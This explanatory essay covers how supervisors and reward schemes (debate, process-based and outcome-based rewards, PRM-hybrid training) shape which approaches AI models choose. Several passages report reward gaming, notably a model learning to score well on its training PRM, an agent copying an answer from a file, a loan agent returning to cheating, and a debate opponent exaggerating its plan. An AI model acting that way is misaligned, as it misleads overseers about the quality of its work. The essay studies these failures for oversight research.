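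Reviewers scored the model's ideas higher than the experts' ideas before anyone tried them. After execution, the scores of the model's ideas fell significantly more on every measure, and the experts' ideas scored higher on many measures. Current models may well have better ideas than the one tested, but the result is also about the reviewers, who had preferred the group of ideas whose scores later fell more.

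Wen, Si and colleagues (2025), in *Predicting Empirical AI Research Outcomes with Language Models*, asked a narrower question: which of two methods does better on a set of benchmarks? On pairs from language processing, human experts were right 48.9% of the time, about what they would get by tossing a coin. A model that had trained on about 6,000 pairs with known results, and could look up related papers, was right 64.4% of the time. It reached 77% on the full test set, while leading models without this training did no better than chance. (On the assumptions used earlier for judges of routes, being right 64% of the time recovers a little under half of the possible gain.)

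A developer could train a predictor on the results of projects that other people have finished, then use it to approve an agent's new proposals without trying them first. In MONA's terms, this is closest to delegating the prediction to someone better informed, and it has the same weakness. The predictor might correctly predict that a plan will score well without showing whether the score reflects what people want.

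### Agreeing about research proposals

For many questions, results take too long to wait for, so researchers test models against expert opinion. In *TASTE*, Baig, Joren and Benton (2026) asked ten AI safety researchers to score 135 research proposals written by Claude Opus 4.6. Each proposal received scores from 1 to 5 from four of the researchers, who then discussed their disagreements in pairs and revised their scores.

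Their first judgements hardly agreed. When one researcher preferred one of two proposals for the same question, researchers from the other pair had the same preference 53% of the time. After discussion, overall agreement was 49%. It was higher only among judgements in which a researcher reported strong confidence after the discussion, where it reached 68%. Baig and colleagues found that in 23% of disagreements the researchers had different expectations about facts, such as how well a technique would carry over to new situations, and in 21% they weighed importance, novelty and feasibility differently. In 17%, one of them had misread the proposal.

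The final benchmark contains 92 pairs of proposals in which a confident researcher scored one at least two points higher than the other. Baig and colleagues estimate that an experienced researcher would agree with 77% of these preferences. The best model they tested, Claude Fable 5, agreed with 60%. Most of the others scored close to chance, including Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, which were among the leading models on general tests of AI agents.

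The 77% figure applies only to clear-cut cases, and it measures agreement between people, not whether the preferred proposal would have led to better research. Without the filtering, the researchers agreed about half the time, roughly as often as the experts in the benchmark study predicted results correctly.

Models had particular trouble comparing proposals that answered the same question, which are the comparisons that matter most when choosing an approach. Fable 5 agreed with the researchers on 69% of the 74 pairs in which the proposals answered different questions. Together with its overall score, this implies that it agreed on only about a quarter of the 18 same-question pairs. The models' explanations suggest that they favoured whichever proposal answered the question more directly, despite instructions not to focus on this. Hiding the question raised their accuracy on the same-question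 pairs by 17 percentage points. Eighteen pairs are too few for a precise estimate, but a supervisor that rewards a direct answer would probably also prefer a neat plan for a flood wall over one that starts by checking whether a wall is the right idea.

Another benchmark, *SoundnessBench* (Ho, Liu and colleagues, 2026), measures a related ability. It contains 1,099 machine-learning proposals reconstructed from conference submissions and labelled with the reviewers' soundness scores. A model could do well on this test and still fail to identify the better of two sound proposals.

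*IdeaTaste* (2026) compares more than 90,000 proposals by AI agents, which had read a field's literature up to 2025, with papers that human researchers published in the same field in 2026. Expert reviewers, who didn't know which were which, found the AI proposals weakest in their chance of success and closest to the human papers in presentation. The agents were better at finding the directions that people were working on than at turning them into concrete approaches. Proposals unlike any human paper did worst, so they were probably weaker ideas rather than opportunities that people had missed. The results also suggest that a well-written proposal can look more promising to a supervisor than it is.

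### Comparing two plans or scoring each one

A supervisor can compare two plans side by side or score each one separately. The choice made little difference in the one direct test here, although side-by-side comparison might seem easier because the supervisor only has to decide which plan is better. At maximum effort, Fable 5 matched the researchers' preferences on 60% of the *TASTE* pairs when it saw both proposals together, and 58% when it scored them separately. At low effort, the figures were 48% and 46%.

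Comparing plans in pairs also introduces an error that scoring them separately avoids. Baig and colleagues found that swapping the order of two proposals changed a model's stated probability by up to 25 percentage points. They averaged the two orders to reduce the effect, which doubles the number of judgements. With ten plans, comparing every pair in both orders takes 90 judgements, while scoring each plan takes ten.

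Separate scores can tie when the scale is coarse. The researchers had the models score to two decimal places, which avoids most ties but doesn't make the judgements more accurate.

Either method works only if someone has written at least two plans, and the city's AI system may submit only one, for a wall.

### Letting an opponent propose a better plan

Debate is one way to get a second plan. Geoffrey Irving and colleagues proposed it in 2018 to help people supervise AI systems that know more than they do. Two models argue for opposing answers, and a person decides which model made the better case. Proponents hope that judging an argument is easier than finding every flaw alone.

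The usual form of debate might not help with the choice of approach. If the opponent can win only by finding a mistake in the plan for a flood wall, a plan with no mistakes will win even if another approach would be better. The rules would have to let the opponent win by arguing that restoring the wetlands would bring a larger net benefit. The official would then have a rival plan to consider without having to think of one.

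How much a rival plan helps depends on how good it is and how reliably the judge picks the better plan. The wall had a net benefit of $20 million and the wetlands $45 million. If the opponent proposes the wetlands and the official picks the better plan two thirds of the time, the expected benefit rises from $20 million to about $37 million. If the opponent instead proposes buying the most exposed homes, worth only $10 million, the official will sometimes choose that by mistake, and the expected benefit falls to about $17 million. A rival plan is therefore worth hearing if it has a reasonable chance of being much better, even when the judge is unreliable.

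The opponent may not think of the wetlands. Models often favour the same solutions, as Hou and Tang found with logic puzzles, so two copies of one model may argue over details of the same wall. A developer could reduce this risk by telling the opponent to use a different approach, or by having several opponents propose plans independently.

Rewarding the opponent for winning also gives it a reason to exaggerate. MONA doesn't prevent this, because making a plan sound better than it is takes only one step. A rival plan has an unfair advantage if the first plan includes detailed costs and the rival offers only promises. The official could require the same estimates for both plans, such as the cost and the damage prevented, with evidence for each, and have supervisors check them one at a time. These step checks would make the comparison more reliable.

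## Combining feedback on steps with feedback on results

For flood policy, a supervisor has to predict which approach will work, because the results may take decades to appear. For a mathematics problem or a program, a developer can often check the result and combine that check with feedback on the steps, which is called a hybrid scheme. Hybrid schemes usually make a model more accurate, but this can happen because the model chooses better approaches or because it makes fewer mistakes in the approaches it already uses. Step checking doesn't compare approaches, and a hybrid scheme makes up for this only if it leads the model to choose better ones.

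### Two routes and four rewards

Suppose a model can tackle a geometry problem in two ways. Route A uses similar triangles, takes four steps and reaches the right answer 90% of the time. Route B uses coordinates, takes eight steps and reaches the right answer 40% of the time. Every step on both routes is sound. An attempt fails when the model reaches an expression it can't simplify and so gives no answer.

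The table shows the average reward for each route under four different rules.

| Reward | Route A | Route B | Favours |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 per sound step | 0.4 | 0.8 | B |
| 0.1 per sound step, plus 1 for a right answer | 1.3 | 1.2 | A |
| 0.15 per sound step, plus 1 for a right answer | 1.5 | 1.6 | B |
| 1 for a right answer, plus 0.15 per sound step only if the answer is right | 1.44 | 0.88 | A |

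Rewarding only the steps favours B because it has more of them. Adding one point for the right answer helps A, which gains 0.5 points more than B on average because it is more likely to succeed. But B's four extra steps outweigh that advantage once the reward per step exceeds 0.125 points. A developer who doesn't know the lengths and success rates of the possible routes can't tell whether a given reward per step is low enough to prevent this.

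Under the last rule, A's average reward is 0.9 × 1.6 = 1.44 and B's is 0.4 × 2.2 = 0.88. A scores higher whatever the reward per step, because it receives an average of 3.6 step rewards and B receives 3.2. This doesn't hold for every pair of routes. If B had ten steps, it would receive an average of four step rewards, and it would score higher than A if each were worth more than 1.25.

### Step rewards that cancel out

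A reward for steps can also leave the ranking of routes entirely to the outcome. Andrew Ng, Daishi Harada and Stuart Russell set out the method, *potential-based shaping*, in 1999. The developer gives every partial solution a number, its potential, such as an estimate of how close it is to being finished. The bonus for a step is the potential after it minus the potential before it. Over a whole solution with n steps, the bonuses add up to

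(Φ₁ − Φ₀) + (Φ₂ − Φ₁) + … + (Φₙ − Φₙ₋₁) = Φₙ − Φ₀

because every potential in between appears once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign. If the developer sets the potential of every finished attempt to zero, the total is −Φ₀. Both routes start from the same problem, so they get the same total.

Suppose the geometry problem starts with a potential of 0.5. On route A, the potential rises to 0.6, 0.7 and 0.8, then drops to zero at the end, so the bonuses are +0.1, +0.1, +0.1 and −0.8. On route B, it rises by 0.05 for each of seven steps, then drops from 0.85 to zero. The bonuses total −0.5 on both routes. With a point for the right answer, A earns 0.4 and B earns −0.1, so the gap is 0.5, the same as without bonuses.

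These potentials were poor estimates, since they made B look as promising as A. The ranking stayed the same because the reward for the last step cancelled whatever the earlier steps had added. Good potentials can still speed up learning by giving the model feedback before it finishes. But for the same reason, they can't make it prefer one route over another if both earn the same reward for the outcome.

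### Progress rewards

Setlur and colleagues started from this idea when they designed their progress rewards. Their potential is the chance that a separate model, the prover, would succeed from a given point. In training, they scored each step as

Q(s, a) + α × (the prover's progress)

where Q is the policy's own chance of success after the step and α sets the weight of the bonus.

Each step gets the bonus for its own progress but not for the progress of later steps, so the bonuses don't cancel as they do in potential-based shaping, and they can change which route training favours. Suppose the prover finishes the geometry problem 95% of the time after the first step of route A and 60% after the first step of route B. The bonus then adds to A's lead. But a prover that is bad at similar triangles might succeed 30% of the time after A's first step and 90% after B's. If α is 1 and we leave out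 the starting value that both routes share, A scores 0.9 + 0.3 = 1.2 and B scores 0.4 + 0.9 = 1.3, so training favours B. The paper warns, on theoretical grounds, against this kind of conflict between prover and policy.

They first tried the method on a toy task in which a policy had to produce a hidden sequence of five numbers within a longer sequence, and got the outcome reward only if all five were there in order. With progress rewards, a mediocre policy reached 100% accuracy in 350 rounds of training. Training on the outcome alone was ineffective, because a policy that had found three of the five numbers got no credit for them.

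On MATH, training on progress and outcomes together made the policies over 6% more accurate than training with an ORM, and it needed a fifth to a sixth as many samples. A search guided by both was over 8% more accurate than best-of-N with an ORM. These gains were large for 2024, when adding automatically trained PRMs had typically improved on ORMs by only 1% or 2%.

Some of their measurements concern how widely a policy explores different routes to a solution. An outcome reward discourages every step of a failed attempt equally, while a progress reward can still encourage promising early steps. If this leads a policy to explore more, it should more often solve a problem in at least one of many attempts. For the 2-billion-parameter policy, the share of problems solved at least once was more than 7% higher than with outcome training at every number of attempts up to 128. With 64 attempts or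 more, the outcome-trained policy did worse than it had before reinforcement learning. Combined with search, the progress-trained policy also solved many more of the problems that the original policy had failed to solve in 256 attempts.

These results suggest that the policy found new approaches, though it may also have become better at completing old ones. The study didn't sort the solutions by approach.

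### When step scores are the only reward

Two studies from 2026 show what can happen when a model is trained without feedback on results. In *PRPO*, Ding, Lv and colleagues (2026) trained a 7-billion-parameter mathematics model on step scores alone. Its answers became shorter and shorter until it was writing meaningless strings.

This is the opposite of the geometry example, where rewarding steps favours the longer route. The results differ because Ding and colleagues compared each score with an average, so below-average steps earned a negative reward. If every step earns −0.1, route A earns −0.4, route B earns −0.8, and stopping immediately earns zero. They hypothesise that the model has to write several mediocre early steps to reach a good one, and that the combined penalty for those steps outweighs the later reward.

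Agrawal, Liu and Huang (2026), in *VeriGate*, saw a different failure when they used the product of the step scores as the whole reward. A 1.5-billion-parameter model trained this way solved 14.2% of MATH-500, compared with 39.8% after outcome training. Its step scores rose quickly during training while its accuracy stayed flat. On a set of hard problems, its solutions averaged 0.51 on the PRM used in training and 0.03 on another PRM, so it had probably learned to score well on that particular PRM. A 7-billion-parameter model did about as well with step scores (61.0%) as with outcomes (61.7%), so the damage isn't inevitable.

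PRPO, proposed by Ding and colleagues, adds an outcome term to the score of every step. The term is positive if the attempt did better than the model's other attempts at the problem and negative if it did worse. Ding and colleagues gave 1 for a right answer and −1 for a wrong one, so route A averages 0.8 and route B averages −0.2, a gap of 1. Step scores run from 0 to 1, and PRPO divides them by 0.289 before adding them, so the first step of B would have to score about 0.29 higher than the first step of A to cancel the gap. The outcome usually determines which route is preferred, but a scorer with a strong enough bias towards one kind of opening can still reverse the preference.

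PRPO raised a smaller model's accuracy on MATH from 61.2% to 64.4%. Simply adding the average step score to the outcome reward gave 64.0%, so most of the gain didn't depend on the new method. The division into steps mattered far more. PRPO divides a solution at points where the model's prediction of what comes next is uncertain, which often fall between pieces of reasoning. Cutting solutions into equal pieces instead reduced accuracy to 29.8%.

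### Making step scores depend on the outcome

Another way to keep step scores from overriding the outcome is to let the outcome determine how much they count. *Process Rewards for Outcome-Guided Reasoning Steps in LLM Reinforcement Learning* (Rezaei Ravari, Lehmann and Vahdati, 2026) does this with a method called PROGRS. The model writes several solutions to a problem, and a PRM gives each one an overall step score. Correct solutions keep their scores as a bonus. PROGRS subtracts the wrong solutions' average score from each of their scores, so as a group they gain nothing.

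In the geometry example every step is sound, so all the failed attempts get about the same step score, and subtracting the average leaves each of them close to zero. PROGRS therefore works here like the last rule in the table, rewarding steps only when the answer is right. It also averages the step scores instead of adding them up, so B gets no advantage from having more steps.

Rezaei Ravari and colleagues describe a case in which the model reasoned well from a bad assumption. Asked for the largest possible value of (wx + xy + yz) / (w² + x² + y² + z²) for positive numbers, the model assumed that all four numbers were equal and got 3/4. The right answer is (1 + √5)/4, or about 0.81. The reasoning was tidy, and the PRM gave it 0.736. The wrong solutions to this problem averaged 0.643, so PROGRS subtracted that average and cut the bonus to 0.093. That removed most of the undeserved reward,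 but this solution still did better than the average wrong one. The PRM had missed the bad assumption, and only the check on the answer kept the solution from competing with correct ones.

Subtracting the average was essential. Without it, accuracy on MATH-500 was 67.8%, lower than the 69.7% from outcome training.

*SCOPE-RL* gives no reward for the steps of a wrong solution. For a right one, it turns its step categories into a reward:

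share of useful steps × penalties for other steps × a discount for length

The penalties are small for mechanical steps, such as routine algebra, and larger for redundant steps, needless reversals and errors. If every step is useful, route A scores about 0.50 on average and route B scores 0.19. But if three of A's four steps are routine calculation, its average falls to 0.12, below B's, even though B succeeds less than half as often. The rule can therefore steer a model away from the more reliable route because its steps are routine.

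This reward belongs to the second stage of SCOPE-RL, but most of the improvement in accuracy came from the first. In the first stage, when fewer than half of the attempts at a problem succeed, the model gets a list of sub-questions to answer before the main one. Another model, given the final answer, wrote these in advance. The model being trained earns credit for each sub-question until it gets one wrong, and a right final answer counts only if all the sub-questions are right too. With four sub-questions, a model that gets the third wrong but still solves the problem earns 0.25 out of 1. The sub-questions largely determine the solution method, so the model gains little reward by using a different one.

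Average accuracy on four tests was 55.8% after outcome training, 65.9% after the first stage and 66.4% after the second. The second stage mainly shortened the solutions, from an average of 6,948 tokens to 5,815. With another set of training problems, it raised accuracy by 2.4 percentage points.

*LeTS* (Zhang, Yang and colleagues, 2025) applies a similar method to agents that search for information. It adjusts the size of the outcome reward at each step while aiming to keep its sign. In a successful attempt, searches that find new documents get more credit than searches that repeat earlier ones. In a weaker attempt, searches are penalised less if they found the same documents as a successful attempt. The agent made 30.85% fewer searches, and accuracy rose. Because LeTS compares attempts, it pulls the agent towards whichever route has worked. But a failed attempt may have been following a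 better route that used different documents, and LeTS would penalise its searches more heavily.

### Using step scores when every attempt fails

VeriGate, Agrawal and colleagues' method, does the reverse of SCOPE-RL's second stage. It uses step scores only when all attempts at a problem are wrong. Common forms of outcome training reward attempts for doing better than their group, so when every attempt fails, the model gets no useful signal. This happens often on hard problems. Before training, the 1.5-billion-parameter model failed every attempt on 45.6% of MATH problems.

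When some attempts succeed and others fail, VeriGate uses only the outcome. If the model makes eight attempts at the geometry problem, four by each route, the chance that all eight fail is about 1 in 77,000. VeriGate would therefore almost always use only the outcome, which favours route A.

On a harder problem where every attempt fails, VeriGate gives each step its own score plus the scores of all the steps after it. If every sound step scores 1, the first step of a four-step route gets 4 and the first step of an eight-step route gets 8. Training would then favour the longer route, as it does when only steps are rewarded. A good PRM would lower the scores after a mistake, but it might not lower them for an attempt that was sound but got stuck.

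The gate still made a clear difference. Across six tests, the smaller model averaged 24.8% after outcome training, 27.8% with VeriGate and 21.7% with VeriGate's step rewards but no gate. (Agrawal and colleagues report an improvement of about 20%, but this averages the relative gains, and one test on which accuracy rose from 15.1% to 27.7% accounts for most of it.)

### Putting a price on starting again

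The schemes described so far reward a model for what it does during an attempt. *Re²* (Wang, Xu and colleagues, 2026) also rewards a model for giving up and starting again instead of continuing, and sets that reward to the expected success of a fresh attempt.

Wang and colleagues began with evidence that a bad start is hard to recover from. They took incorrect solutions, cut them off at different points, and had the model continue from there. For most of these solutions, continuing from just the first 20% was significantly less accurate than starting from scratch. Longer solutions to the same problem were also less likely to be right. In the individual cases they examined, the long solutions usually went wrong early, for example by following the wrong path or overanalysing the problem's assumptions.

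In training, the model writes eight solutions to each problem, and the method cuts each one off at a random point. From each partial solution the model writes eight continuations, which can end in a right answer, a wrong answer or a decision to start again. A right answer earns 1 and a wrong one earns 0. Starting again earns

P(right) × (1 − P(restart)ᴿ) / (1 − P(restart))

where the probabilities come from continuations of the other partial solutions, and R is the largest number of rounds allowed, which was five.

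Suppose the model chooses routes A and B equally often and never restarts. A fresh attempt then succeeds 0.5 × 0.9 + 0.5 × 0.4 = 65% of the time. On route B, the model has a 40% chance if it continues, so it does better to restart, while on route A it does better to continue. Once it has learned to leave B every time, half of its attempts end in a restart and 45% in a right answer. The formula then gives an overall success rate of 0.45 × (1 − 0.5⁵) / 0.5, or about 87%, up from 65%, although the model has become no better at carrying out either route.

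This works only if the model already takes the better route fairly often. If it chose A 5% of the time and always abandoned B, it would find A within five rounds only 23% of the time and succeed about 20% of the time. Staying with B would be better, since B succeeds 40% of the time. The formula also does not account for the extra computing, unlike Weitzman's rule for deciding when to stop searching.

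Training raised the share of solutions that ended in a restart from 0.5% to over 30%. Across five models, average accuracy was 2.7 to 5.8 percentage points higher than after outcome training with a similar amount of generated text. But these tests didn't limit restarts, so some of the gain came from making more attempts. When Wang and colleagues counted every restart as an attempt and took a majority vote, their method led consistently only with more than 64 attempts, and could do worse with few.

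### Evidence that the routes improved

The table gives the main results for the schemes from 2025 and 2026. The models and tests differ between rows, so the results aren't comparable.

| Scheme | Test | Outcome training | Hybrid scheme |
|---|---|---|---|
| PROGRS, 1.5-billion-parameter model | MATH-500 | 69.7% | 74.9% |
| PRPO, 1.5-billion-parameter model | MATH | 61.2% | 64.4% |
| VeriGate, 1.5-billion-parameter model | Average of six | 24.8% | 27.8% |
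| SCOPE-RL, 8-billion-parameter model | Average of four | 55.8% | 66.4% |
| LeTS, 7-billion-parameter model | Average of four | 39.0% | 41.6% |
| Re², 7-billion-parameter model | Average of five | 41.7% | 47.5% |

The gains can also vary with the model and the test. With a 7-billion-parameter model, PROGRS reached 81.5% on MATH-500, compared with 77.3% for a model trained only on outcomes. But on a set of 40 competition problems, the outcome-trained model scored higher, at 66.0% to 57.0%.

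None of these accuracy figures shows that a model chose better approaches. To find out, researchers could classify the model's solutions by approach before and after training, as *Reshaping Reasoning in LLMs* did for outcome training. The papers on PROGRS, PRPO, VeriGate and LeTS don't report anything similar.

Re² comes closest to measuring the choice of route, because a restart is a visible decision to abandon one. Its model restarted less often on easier problems. On problems that the original model never solved, it nearly always restarted and still failed, so the method didn't supply routes that the model lacked. Accuracy rose most, from 51.2% to 81.7%, on problems that the outcome-trained model solved about half the time, which is consistent with better selection among existing routes. But a model may also restart because it made a mistake on a good route, and Wang and colleagues don't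 separate these two reasons for restarting.

*SCOPE-RL* has the only direct comparison of successful solutions. Three experts compared 200 pairs of correct solutions and preferred the one from SCOPE-RL over the one from outcome training 70.5% of the time. They judged qualities such as clarity, conciseness and coherence, which a model can improve without changing its approach. The second stage may also have reduced variety. On one set of 15 competition problems, the model solved 14 at least once in 128 attempts after the first stage and 12 after the second. The difference is only two problems, but *SCOPE-RL* also interprets it as a small loss of diversity in exchange for cleaner solutions.

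### When both routes succeed

All these schemes need a result that someone or something can check during training. Rezaei Ravari and colleagues note that extending PROGRS to other tasks would require another way to group the attempts, such as feedback from tools or a trained evaluator.

A right-or-wrong check on the result can't rank two routes that both succeed. Suppose a checker passes any iron review whose conclusion follows from the trials. The pooled review takes four steps and is worth 60 points to the reader, while the sorted review takes six and is worth 90. Both pass, and although two rules that also count steps do rank them, neither accounts for what the reader learns. Adding 0.15 per step to the outcome score of 1 gives the pooled review 1.6 and the sorted review 1.9, so the better review wins only because it is longer. SCOPE-RL's discount for length gives them 0.55 and 0.51 if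 every step counts as useful, which puts the worse review first.

A developer could replace the pass mark with a score for how useful the review is. The developer could then rank the two by outcome, but the model would also be rewarded for raising the score without writing a better review. This can happen even with simple measures. Zhang and colleagues scored answers by how many words they shared with the correct answer, because earlier work had found that models learned to game a requirement for an exact match.

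Rewarding steps only after a success doesn't remove this incentive. An agent that copied the answer to the geometry problem from a file, and took four steps that all looked sound, would earn 1.6 under the last rule in the first table, while Route A earns only 1.44. A supervisor who recognised the copying could penalise it, but a checker that tested only whether each step was correct would give the full bonus. In the loan experiment with MONA, the agent also went back to cheating when its approval depended on the result of its action.

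### Using predicted results to break ties

Ought's intermediate design for a business adviser limits the influence of outcomes by using the predictor of long-term results only to break ties between actions that people have already approved.

For the geometry problem, a supervisor who saw that both routes were sound might rate them equally, and a reasonably accurate predictor would then choose A. The design could also handle the flood question. Suppose an official gives the wall a score of 80 out of 100, the wetlands 78 and buying the most exposed homes 55, and treats scores within five points of the best as equal. The predictor then compares only the wall and the wetlands. If it has learned enough from earlier projects, it chooses the wetlands for their larger net benefit. It can do this before any flood happens, and it can rank two workable policies because it predicts the size of the net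 benefit instead of a pass or a fail.

How much the predictor matters depends on what counts as a tie. A score of 70 from the official would have put the wetlands outside the margin, and the city would have built the wall. Widening the margin to ten points would include the wetlands again. With a wide enough margin, the predictor alone would determine the decision.

A narrow margin also limits gaming. The predictor might score a plan highly because it would make the flood statistics look good, but it could select that plan only if the official had already rated it near the top. As long as the system that proposes plans learns only from people's judgements, its training gives it no incentive to produce plans that the predictor scores highly. That protection weakens if the developer later trains the system on the plans the predictor selected, because predicted results would then also shape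 the proposals.

The predictor has to learn from past results, and few cities have completed enough flood projects to provide them. Ought also described it as a black box, so an official might not know why it rated one plan higher. Picking the wrong plan does little harm if the two really are close. But the design is most useful when two plans look equally good and one is much better, and in that case the official has to rely on a prediction that nobody can explain.

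Ought gave other examples in which results shape only part of the process. A search engine could judge pages by questions that people understand, such as whether the author is an expert, and use readers' ratings only to decide how much weight to give each answer. WebGPT, a question-answering system from OpenAI, relied more on results, because it learned its search strategies from ratings of its final answers. Ought thought that society would probably be in good shape if most advanced systems were largely process-based and used small amounts of outcome-based optimisation. Ought didn't test the business adviser, so we don't know how small that amount would have to be.
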